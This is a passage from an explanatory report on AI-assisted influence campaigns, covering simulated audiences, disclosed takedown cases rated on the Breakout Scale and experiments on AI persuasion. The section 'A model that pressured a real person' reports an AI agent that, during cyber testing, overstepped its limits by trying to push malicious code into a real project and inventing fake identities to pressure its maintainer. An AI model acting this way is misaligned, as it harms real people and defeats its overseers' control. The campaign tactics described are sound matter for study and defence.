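Usman and Williamson held exposure to campaign posts fixed. In each trial, 12 ordinary agents discussed a question about platform policy for six rounds. From the second round on, every agent saw four posts by other ordinary agents and one campaign post per round. A single account wrote all the campaign posts in one condition, and four accounts wrote them in another. In both conditions, the ordinary agents saw campaign posts 60 times per trial. The experiment had 448 trials, including control conditions, and used seven models from four families.

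The researchers measured how far agents moved towards the campaign's side on a scale from −3 to +3. With the four small models, four sources moved agents 0.057 points further than one source did (95% interval −0.009 to 0.125). With three larger models, the difference was −0.040 points (interval −0.113 to 0.035), slightly favouring one source. Neither difference was statistically significant. Usman and Williamson concluded that distributing the argument had no reliable advantage when exposure was equal.

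In the four-factor chain, extra accounts may still increase reach, but this experiment gives no good reason to add a bonus for persuasive effect. It doesn't rule out a small bonus, since the interval for the smaller models extends to 0.125 points. It also can't establish how people respond when several apparent strangers agree. A real reader might treat that agreement as evidence, or recognise one of the accounts as belonging to someone in their own community.

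The experiment found one consistent effect, which was unrelated to the campaign. Agents who saw a feed of popular posts by other agents used slightly more similar wording than agents who saw only the topic. Agents can use similar wording without agreeing, so a researcher who infers opinions from the language of simulated posts could mistake imitation for persuasion.

### Whether simulated readers respond as people do

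All these results depend on how well a formula or a language model simulates a person. Researchers can check this by giving people and models the same arguments.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed their mind. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not, and asked eight language models to play the original poster. They measured the models' agreement with the real posters using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. They misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

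The models also differed in how often they treated replies as persuasive. The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 32% of the replies and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite about 80%. The real posters, by design, had accepted exactly half. Replacing GLM-4.7 with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite in a simulated campaign could more than double the number of simulated people won over by the same posts. Anthropic's test, in which Claude plays the targets, could have a similar problem wherever the targets' reactions affect the points awarded.

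No model could score perfectly on this task, since one poster may accept an argument that another would reject. The forum's users are also unusual because they have invited others to challenge them. But some of the models' errors were systematic. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight predicted persuasion less often.

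Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, made a closer comparison by simulating each participant individually. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then received each participant's demographic details, personality traits and initial opinions, along with the same comments, and predicted the participant's final opinions.

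On average, this worked better than the Reddit results suggest. The researchers found no systematic bias toward one side in five of the six models. The typical error for an individual was still large, between 0.64 and 0.90 steps on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Llama 3.3 70B, which played every agent in the University of Southern California study, had the largest error.

The errors cancelled out partly because they were averaged across topics and sets of comments. When Pohl and colleagues looked at these separately, differences between people and models reappeared. A real campaign usually pushes one side of one issue, so errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, even in a prediction of its average effect.

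The models also got the pattern of opinion change wrong. People often kept their original opinion, and when they changed it, they tended to move a long way. The models' simulated opinions changed more often and by smaller amounts. The size of people's shifts had a standard deviation of 0.87 steps, and all six models showed significantly less variation. The models also produced too many neutral opinions and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing.

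This is a particular problem for long campaigns. After one exposure, many small shifts can produce the same average as a few large ones. After dozens of exposures, a simulated public that shifts a little each time may end up far from a real public in which most people haven't moved. Pohl and colleagues describe a related danger, "simulation drift", in which each round starts from the slightly wrong opinions the previous round produced. IO Factory processed about 50 exposures per civilian for each of the two opinions in its first campaign, and about 60 for trust in public institutions. It updates opinions with a formula instead of role-play, but its small updates add up in the same way.

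The models did much worse when they had to generate the participants' initial opinions from demographic and personality profiles. Many simulated platforms start from such profiles, so a simulated audience may have the right mix of ages, jobs and party loyalties but start with the wrong opinions on the campaign's issue.

A simulation can produce realistic-looking answers and still respond unrealistically to persuasion. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2026 review, covers validation methods that range from comparing average personality scores to correlating simulated treatment effects with real ones. Only the second kind directly tests whether a simulation gets persuasion right. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports a rank correlation close to zero, across countries, between how realistic the simulated answers were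 and how accurately they reproduced treatment effects.

Even a simulation that gets the average effect right may do so by coincidence or because the model has memorized the published result. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) sets out a stricter check, using experiments that told people how widely others share their concern about climate change. The simulated effect has to be close to the human one, and it has to be largest among people who had most underestimated the consensus. Separate probes test whether the model has memorized the original findings. A simulated influence campaign would need to pass a similar check before its average effect could count as a forecast.

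### Comparing tactics and defences

A simulation can still be useful when its absolute numbers are wrong. If a simulator exaggerates every campaign's effect threefold, it will still rank the campaigns correctly. Simulation also let Buitrago López and colleagues vary the attackers' share of the network and keep everything else the same, whereas nobody can rerun a real election with half as many fake accounts.

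That argument fails when the error differs between the tactics. Since the models in the Reddit study undervalued emotional appeals, a simulation using them would probably underrate an angry campaign relative to one that relies on expert credentials. The ranking deserves more trust if it stays the same when researchers change the reader model and when they change the update rule. In Usman and Williamson's experiment, the sign of the main result changed between the smaller and larger models, which shows why it matters to test more than one reader model.

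Simulations are more reliable for comparisons that depend less on the reader's psychology. A researcher can test whether a limit on new accounts reduces the number of simulated users who see a campaign's posts, or whether a detection system flags accounts that repeatedly share one another's posts. The researcher knows which simulated accounts belong to the campaign, so they can count how many the system catches and how many innocent users it flags. On a real platform, researchers usually can't identify all of a campaign's accounts. The result still depends on whether the simulated users behave enough like real ones, but it doesn't require a model to predict what would change somebody's mind.

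Usman and Williamson see simulation as a way to reject or refine theories of how campaigns work before running costly or risky studies with people. Given their own result, for example, a researcher who believes that four accounts persuade better than one has a reason to match exposure in the human experiment and to look for something about human readers that the simulated ones lacked.

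## Account survival and reach in disclosed operations

Outside a simulation, platforms delete accounts and most people never see a given post. The best public evidence of how real campaigns fare comes from takedown reports, in which a platform or an AI company describes an operation it found and removed. Several operations in recent reports completed most of the steps scored in Anthropic's test. Nearly all of them reached few people, and most of those with a large audience had it before they started using AI.

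### What investigators can see

OpenAI's reports usually describe the people behind an operation, what they did, what they asked the model to write, and how much impact OpenAI thinks the operation had. Anthropic's reports also list web domains and account names so that other companies can look for them.

The operators' prompts sometimes include plans and staff reports, but Anthropic writes that it cannot see what happens once an operation goes live. To estimate the audience, investigators search public websites for posts that match the model's output, then note the views and followers each platform displays. They miss posts that a platform has already deleted and can easily miss those the operators reworded.

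Account survival and reach don't measure whether readers changed their minds. To find that out, researchers have to survey people who saw the posts, as some did for Russian accounts active in 2016.

### One operation on the Breakout Scale

Both companies summarise impact using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories describe how far content has spread:

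| Category | Where the content has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, without leaving the community where it started |
| 2 | Several platforms without reaching new communities, or one platform with some spread to new communities |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people, who amplify it |
| 6 | A policy response or a call to violence |

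OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) gives enough detail to trace how an operation's rating was reached. The operation came from Russia and appeared to be the work of a marketing company. It published articles and videos for audiences in Africa and the UK under the names of invented news outlets.

The operators used X, YouTube, TikTok and a set of websites, which rules out Category 1. Category 3 also requires the content to spread among people outside the operation. The main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. A YouTube channel and a TikTok channel that used an AI-generated newsreader had about 1,900 followers each. The YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

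In October 2024, OpenAI had nevertheless put the operation in Category 3, largely because several UK-based websites seemed to have agreed to carry its content. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the sites' administrators knowing. OpenAI therefore lowered its rating to Category 2.

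The rating fell because investigators learned how the content had got onto the British sites, not because of how many people had read it there. A Breakout category therefore can't be converted into the reach term of the four-factor chain, but view counts can set an upper limit on reach. If the YouTube channel had targeted a country with ten million adults, and every view had come from a different one of them, it would have reached about 2.6% of them.

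A higher category does not guarantee a larger audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation that defended an alleged Russian cult leader after his arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts usually got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 4 because regional news outlets appeared to have published some of its articles. The same report covers an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI placed that operation lower, at the top of Category 3, because it had not seen mainstream outlets amplify it. The Argentine outlets may have had many readers, but OpenAI gives no figure for them.

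### What the operations produced

The table below has nine entries from 2026 reports. The first six come from OpenAI: four from its February report, one from *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and one from *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). The last three come from Anthropic's September misuse report.

| Operation | Output and accounts | Visible audience | Company's rating |
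|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", on the arrest in Argentina | Articles and comments; six Facebook Pages posing as news outlets | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical post; some articles in regional news outlets | Low Category 4 |
| "No Bell", pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Long articles and posts for Pages posing as news outlets | About 3,000 followers for one Page, almost none for three others; articles on African news sites | Low Category 4 |
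| "Fish Food", linked to Rybar | Posts and comments for Rybar accounts and apparently unrelated ones | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | Top of Category 3 |
| Chinese campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi | Memes, videos and hashtags on several platforms | At most 4 views for the YouTube videos found and 108 for a meme | No category; not much impact |
| Two Chinese campaigns on US technology policy | Comments and cartoons, mostly on X | Little or no engagement for most posts | Category 1 |
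| International Burke Institute, promoted from Russia | Social media posts, a website and Telegram channels | Few views per post; generally 10,000–20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Low Category 3 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites; over 300 X accounts | Little observable engagement | Category 2 |
| Commercial platform targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts, a fake news site and invented dossiers | Only the operator's own figures | Category 2 |
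| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Category 4 |

The Malaysian platform came closest to covering a whole campaign. According to Anthropic, a technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, ran fake accounts, rewrote news and tracked results. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had spread into authentic communities. An evaluator scoring completed tasks would probably have rated it well above the radio operation in Bangui, even though the Bangui operation had the higher Breakout rating.

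In most of these cases, people planned and directed the work and used the model for parts of it, so we can't infer how far a campaign run entirely by Mythos 5.1 would spread. But the cases do show that completing a campaign's steps often produces almost no audience, whatever mix of people and software does the work.

### Accounts that vanish and accounts that nobody notices

Platforms removed many of the accounts quickly. In the campaign against Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, the operator wrote in a status report that it had lost almost 200 accounts within days. X appears to have suspended a whole group of accounts tied to one of the Chinese technology campaigns, independently of OpenAI's investigation. Meta banned the "No Bell" Pages, including the one with 3,000 followers.

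We can't calculate a survival rate from these losses because the reports don't give the number of accounts the operators started with. Losing 200 accounts would have crippled the campaign against Takaichi if it had started with 220, but would have been only a nuisance if it had started with 2,000. How long the accounts lasted also matters, though one that survives for only a week could still be useful to the operators if that is the last week before an election.

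Accounts that stayed online didn't necessarily attract an audience, though. One YouTube channel in the same campaign was still online a month after its creation. It had posted the same video of Takaichi three times, and no copy had more than four views by OpenAI's count.

An operation can also outlast its accounts. "Stop News" returned with the same outlet names after OpenAI and other companies disrupted it in 2024. One "No Bell" Page that posed as a Kenyan news outlet was previously named "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators acquired it from an unrelated supplier. A team with money can therefore replace an account fairly easily, but replacing its followers is harder unless the team can buy an account that already has real ones.

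### Where the large audiences came from

The Rybar case is close to an experiment on whether the text or the account matters more for reach. An operator used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The first tweet therefore had more than 2,600 times as many views as the second, and its account had more than 700 times as many followers.

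Six accounts are a small sample, and the tweets were not identical. But differences in wording between tweets from a single prompt are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and OpenAI also thinks the follower counts were the more likely cause. A grader reading the six tweets in a sandbox would presumably have scored them similarly.

Established media outlets had the same advantage on a larger scale. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the material through radio and global television. In the Central African Republic, Claude helped a Russian-speaking operator prepare material faster for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that already had a frequency and listeners. The Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

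Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users prepared content for Russian state outlets such as RT and Sputnik. The published material it could match to Claude's text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude, so the audience of RT or Sputnik is a poor estimate of the audience for Claude's text.

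Other operators reached existing audiences by getting articles onto real news sites. Many of the "No Bell" articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 online articles with that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. Placing an article this way may require only deceiving or paying one editor. In the Argentine case, OpenAI could not confirm how the articles were accepted.

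The International Burke Institute also borrowed reputations, claiming on its website that its experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that cast Russia in a favourable light. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute disputed the newspaper Le Monde's coverage of these findings. Its statement did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

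One of the operators also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels. If each had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, the channels had 120,000 to 240,000 in total, across at least five countries. Some of those followers may be fake, and real ones don't read every post. OpenAI put more weight on the infrastructure, which the operators could expand later, than on the audience so far. That is reasonable as a warning, but it is a forecast that the low post views don't yet support.

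### When operators count activity as success

Operators have reasons to present output as influence. The best-known example is the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind Doppelganger, a campaign that cloned the websites of Western newspapers to publish pro-Russian articles. Internal files leaked to journalists in 2024 show that the agency reported its output of posts and comments as achievements and cited Western exposés of the campaign as proof of its impact. The historian Thomas Rid concluded from the files that the agency was misleading its funders in Moscow as well as its targets abroad.

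The Chinese case provides similar internal evidence, because a user associated with law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish the unit's status reports. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments, and some of that engagement may have come from the operation's own accounts.

Quotas encourage the same habit among lower-level workers. In the Argentine operation, a worker in Pakistan had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account and to report progress to a supervisor daily. A worker can meet that quota even if nobody outside the operation reads the posts.

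The Malaysian platform went further by generating artificial views that made its work look successful. Its dashboard let users set how many views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account. The dashboard also recorded figures in the millions for a senior official. Because the views were artificial, a client could learn almost nothing about Malaysian voters from a rising count.

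Fake engagement also makes it harder to interpret the counts that outside investigators rely on. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications, tested how many fake comments would get through on posts run as advertisements. Instagram had 340% of the expected number after 72 hours. The figure was about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube and zero on TikTok. Comparing raw engagement across platforms could therefore make the campaign with more fake comments look more popular.

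Fake views can raise a total but not lower it, so high engagement is weak evidence of a real audience, while very low engagement is stronger evidence that few people saw a post. A video with four views, for example, had at most four viewers on that platform. The main exception is a post that people copied elsewhere, because investigators may not have found the copies.

### Operations missing from the record

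The published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, not typical misuse. More importantly, neither company can describe operations that nobody has detected.

Disclosed operations can make the reach of AI-assisted campaigns look larger or smaller than it is. A campaign that attracts a large audience also attracts journalists and platform investigators, so it is more likely to be reported. But a careful team that avoids detection may keep its accounts for years, and its results go unreported. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the average reach of published cases would not be a good estimate for all AI-assisted campaigns.

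AI companies also miss work done without their models. ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user plan the campaign against Takaichi, but a later status report indicated that the campaign had gone ahead. The user's reports also described teams using Chinese open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. OpenAI learned about that work only because the user edited the reports with ChatGPT.

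If a company bans an operation in its third week, the low view count doesn't show how many people the operation would have reached in a year. Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network before the network could build an authentic audience. But the fake sites were already publishing in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had at least two and a half months to find readers.

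The companies are also judging their own defences. A report of an alarming operation with a tiny audience suggests that the company is vigilant and its safeguards work. OpenAI had a further stake in its June report, because one campaign criticised data-centre construction and accounts linked to the other spread false claims about ChatGPT's security. To its credit, it wrote that the operation did not appear to have shifted public opinion. The correction to "Stop News" is also reassuring, because OpenAI accepted outside evidence that its first rating was too high. Outsiders would find it harder to show that a rating was too low, because they can't search the prompts.

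### Campaigns that don't need a crowd

Some influence operations have valued lasting accounts over viral posts. In April 2025 Anthropic disclosed one, an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran campaigns for paying clients. *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the business managed 100 personas on Facebook and X in at least four campaigns, which promoted or attacked European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. Claude wrote replies in each persona's voice and decided when the persona should comment, like or re-share. The personas mostly expressed moderate views.

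The personas engaged with "tens of thousands" of authentic accounts, or at least a couple of hundred each. This figure measures what the personas did and is little evidence of how people responded. A persona that likes a stranger's post has engaged with an authentic account whether or not the stranger notices. The number of people who wrote back, and did so again a month later, would be a better sign of influence.

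Anthropic did not treat the lack of viral posts as proof of failure, and said that such operations called for new frameworks covering relationship building and community integration. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, takes up this proposal. It accepts the Breakout Scale for campaigns that seek virality but finds it inadequate for those that don't need wide exposure. Its framework adds individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and "information inherent to models", which presumably includes propaganda that a chatbot has absorbed and repeats to its users.

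Anthropic's ratings support the criticism. An operation linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist on Telegram and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't know the account was AI-assisted. Anthropic rated this operation Category 2. It rated a fake-news operation in Bangladesh Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. People have more reason to believe a message they think is from a friend than a video they scroll past, but the scale doesn't account for this difference.

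The Bangladesh rating also shows that OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about where Category 3 begins. OpenAI put "Stop News" in Category 2 because it was active on several platforms without significant breakout to authentic communities, which seems to describe the Bangladeshi operation too. Anthropic put another operation, run on behalf of the United Arab Emirates, in Category 3 for activity on several social media platforms. Comparing the two companies' ratings is therefore risky, particularly for operations whose content is just starting to reach real outsiders.

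The Emirati case also shows how hard it is to judge influence on a small, powerful audience. The operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. In its overview, Anthropic refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

A campaign can affect public debate without persuading anyone. According to the Chinese status reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up after harassment. OpenAI takes these claims seriously but could not verify most of them, and three of the accounts the unit had targeted were still active in November 2025. If the claims are true, the operation reduced what other people could read, and measuring the popularity of its own posts would not have revealed this.

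The toolkit's approach would catch more of these cases, but only the platforms can see most private messages and repeated contacts. Even they can't tell from a long, friendly exchange whether it changed a belief. A persona might, for example, become popular in a group by agreeing with everyone in it.

### A model that pressured a real person

In July 2026, an AI model used fake accounts to pressure a real person, though no one had instructed it to deceive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had given them internet access and turned off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

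*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, including 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Some of the fake accounts the agents made lasted long enough for other agents to find and reuse them. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that newer models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the scenario.

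This case shows that a model can invent people and use them against a stranger on a real platform, outside a sandbox. We can't tell from one case how often models would do this elsewhere, and AISI warns against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. AISI also couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

The case is an even weaker guide to political persuasion. The fake accounts reached the one software maintainer they needed to convince, but the maintainer said no. Maintainers expect to review strangers' code, and this one could inspect the code instead of trusting the people recommending it. Voters can rarely check a claim about a candidate so directly. Still, AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

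## How far AI messages and conversations move the people who receive them

To find out whether a post changed anyone's mind, and not just how many people saw it, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who didn't. They have now tested AI-written arguments this way on more than 100,000 people. A conversation with a recent model typically moves political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale immediately afterwards. A written message moves them less, and most of the change fades within months.

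### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers ask each participant how strongly they agree with a statement, such as "The government should withdraw tax breaks for private schools", often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign participants to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group reads the AI's argument or discusses it with the AI, while the control group does something unrelated, such as chatting with an AI about a non-political topic. Everyone then answers the question again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

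Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything except the treatment, including traits that nobody measured. The control group matters because answers can change for other reasons, such as that day's news or hearing the question twice. If the average answer rises by five points in the treatment group and two in the control group, the effect is three points. Some researchers also contact the same people weeks or months later to estimate how much of the effect remains.

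A three-point effect on a 100-point scale is an average change in opinion, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved three points, or one person in ten may have moved 30 while the rest did not move. How many people switch sides depends on how many started near the middle. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved three points in the same direction, about 3% would cross the midpoint, which could decide a close referendum. The same shift would take almost nobody across the midpoint if nearly everyone started close to 0 or 100.

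Many papers use "percentage points" for movement on an attitude scale, while others use the term for the share of people who signed a petition or came to support a policy. These are different results, and converting one into the other requires more data.

### What a conversation can do

In one of the best-known early studies, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories explained their reasons to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to those reasons. Their belief fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. Belief in unrelated conspiracies fell too. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, so the model was arguing for the truth with accurate evidence, which covert campaigns rarely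 do.

The largest study of political opinions is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

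The most persuasive conversations were also the least accurate. Across the study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. In the most persuasive combination, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to show whether lies help persuade people. David Rand, a co-author, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

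Elections are a harder test because many voters already have firm views of the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential, 2025 Canadian federal or 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than researchers usually find for video adverts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a covert campaign hides its intent to persuade.

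The comparison with adverts was indirect, because the figures for adverts came from earlier experiments on other people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two directly. A 30–60 second campaign video raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four models raised it by 20.3 points on average. But the models typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, which takes a few minutes just to read. The video had two-thirds of the effect in much less time, so a campaign that struggles to hold people's attention might reasonably prefer it.

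AI models are more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants talked with either a human or an AI, without being told which. The AI systems shifted their views by about 13 or 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, done paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI and 24–34% after talking with a person.

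The models' advantage appears to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

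*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Its literature search ended in May 2025. Several of the studies used versions of GPT-3, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Results also varied between the studies much more than chance would explain. Describing models as about as persuasive as people was fair then, but it understates how persuasive newer models are in long text conversations with strangers.

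### Posts and articles

Most campaigns publish posts and articles, so these effects of long conversations are a poor estimate of what most campaign content does. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message, which is closer to that content. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. By these figures, the message moved readers by about seven points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

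A typical post probably moves people less than seven points, because two hundred words is long for social media and the researchers paid people to take part. An experiment like this sets the attention factor in the four-factor chain close to one. It also delivers the message only once, whereas a campaign may show people dozens of posts. The designers of simulated platforms had to choose for themselves how much the tenth post adds to the first.

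Research on AI-written propaganda began with articles. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles on the same themes as real propaganda. The originals were six English-language articles that probably came from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns, according to Udayavani's *AI-generated propaganda as effective as original propaganda, finds new study* (2024). The researchers generated three articles per topic so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad output, as Stanford HAI's *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024) reports. Among more than 8,000 US adults, the AI articles were almost as persuasive as the originals.

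Even a model that is weak by today's standards could therefore nearly match working propagandists at writing an article. That is not much of an achievement if the propagandists' articles had little influence. According to ISPR's *Study* (2024), Goldstein warned against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, later made the same substitution when its operators began using AI tools. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the site in *Generative propaganda*. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles, and the site doubled its output while its articles stayed about as persuasive. AI use was not randomly assigned, so other changes at the site may have contributed to the growth in output.

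DCWeekly published more articles without changing the effect of each one, so any extra influence had to come from reaching more people or reaching the same people more often.

### How much remains after weeks and months

Four of these studies contacted participants again:

| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, with GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | Effect still present |
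| Candidates in national elections | More than 1 month | About a third |
| UK policies, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| UK policies, with models from 2025 and 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

The figure for candidates comes from an online summary of the election study. The last row comes from the comparison with human experts by Hackenburg and colleagues, who surveyed 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

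The persuasive effect doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If it shrank to 40% of its size every month, only 1% would be left after five months. The 14% that remained after five to ten months suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed. A campaign would still keep far more of the effect by holding its conversations in the final week before a vote than by holding them the previous winter.

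Corrections of conspiracy theories may last longer because few people hear the theory defended again afterwards, whereas people who change their mind about a tax or a candidate soon hear the other side's arguments again. None of these studies tested that explanation.

The lasting effects are also evidence against the common objection that participants in such experiments just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Someone who was only being polite would have little reason to still report a changed view ten months later.

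### Opinions and actions

Some campaigns, like the one in Anthropic's voter suppression scenario, aim to change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions directly in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. After a conversation about a real petition, participants could sign it on a separate website with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

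In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign the petition. It still raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did, so much of the increase came from prompting people to act on a view they already held.

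The researchers found no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, and warned that attitude studies may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is sensible, but the evidence is limited despite the large number of participants, because the correlations compare only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

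The comparison with human experts also tested real donations. Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with the model or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they gave. Getting someone to sign a petition or make a small donation a few minutes after a conversation is also much easier than getting their vote weeks later.

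### Whether manipulative tactics work better

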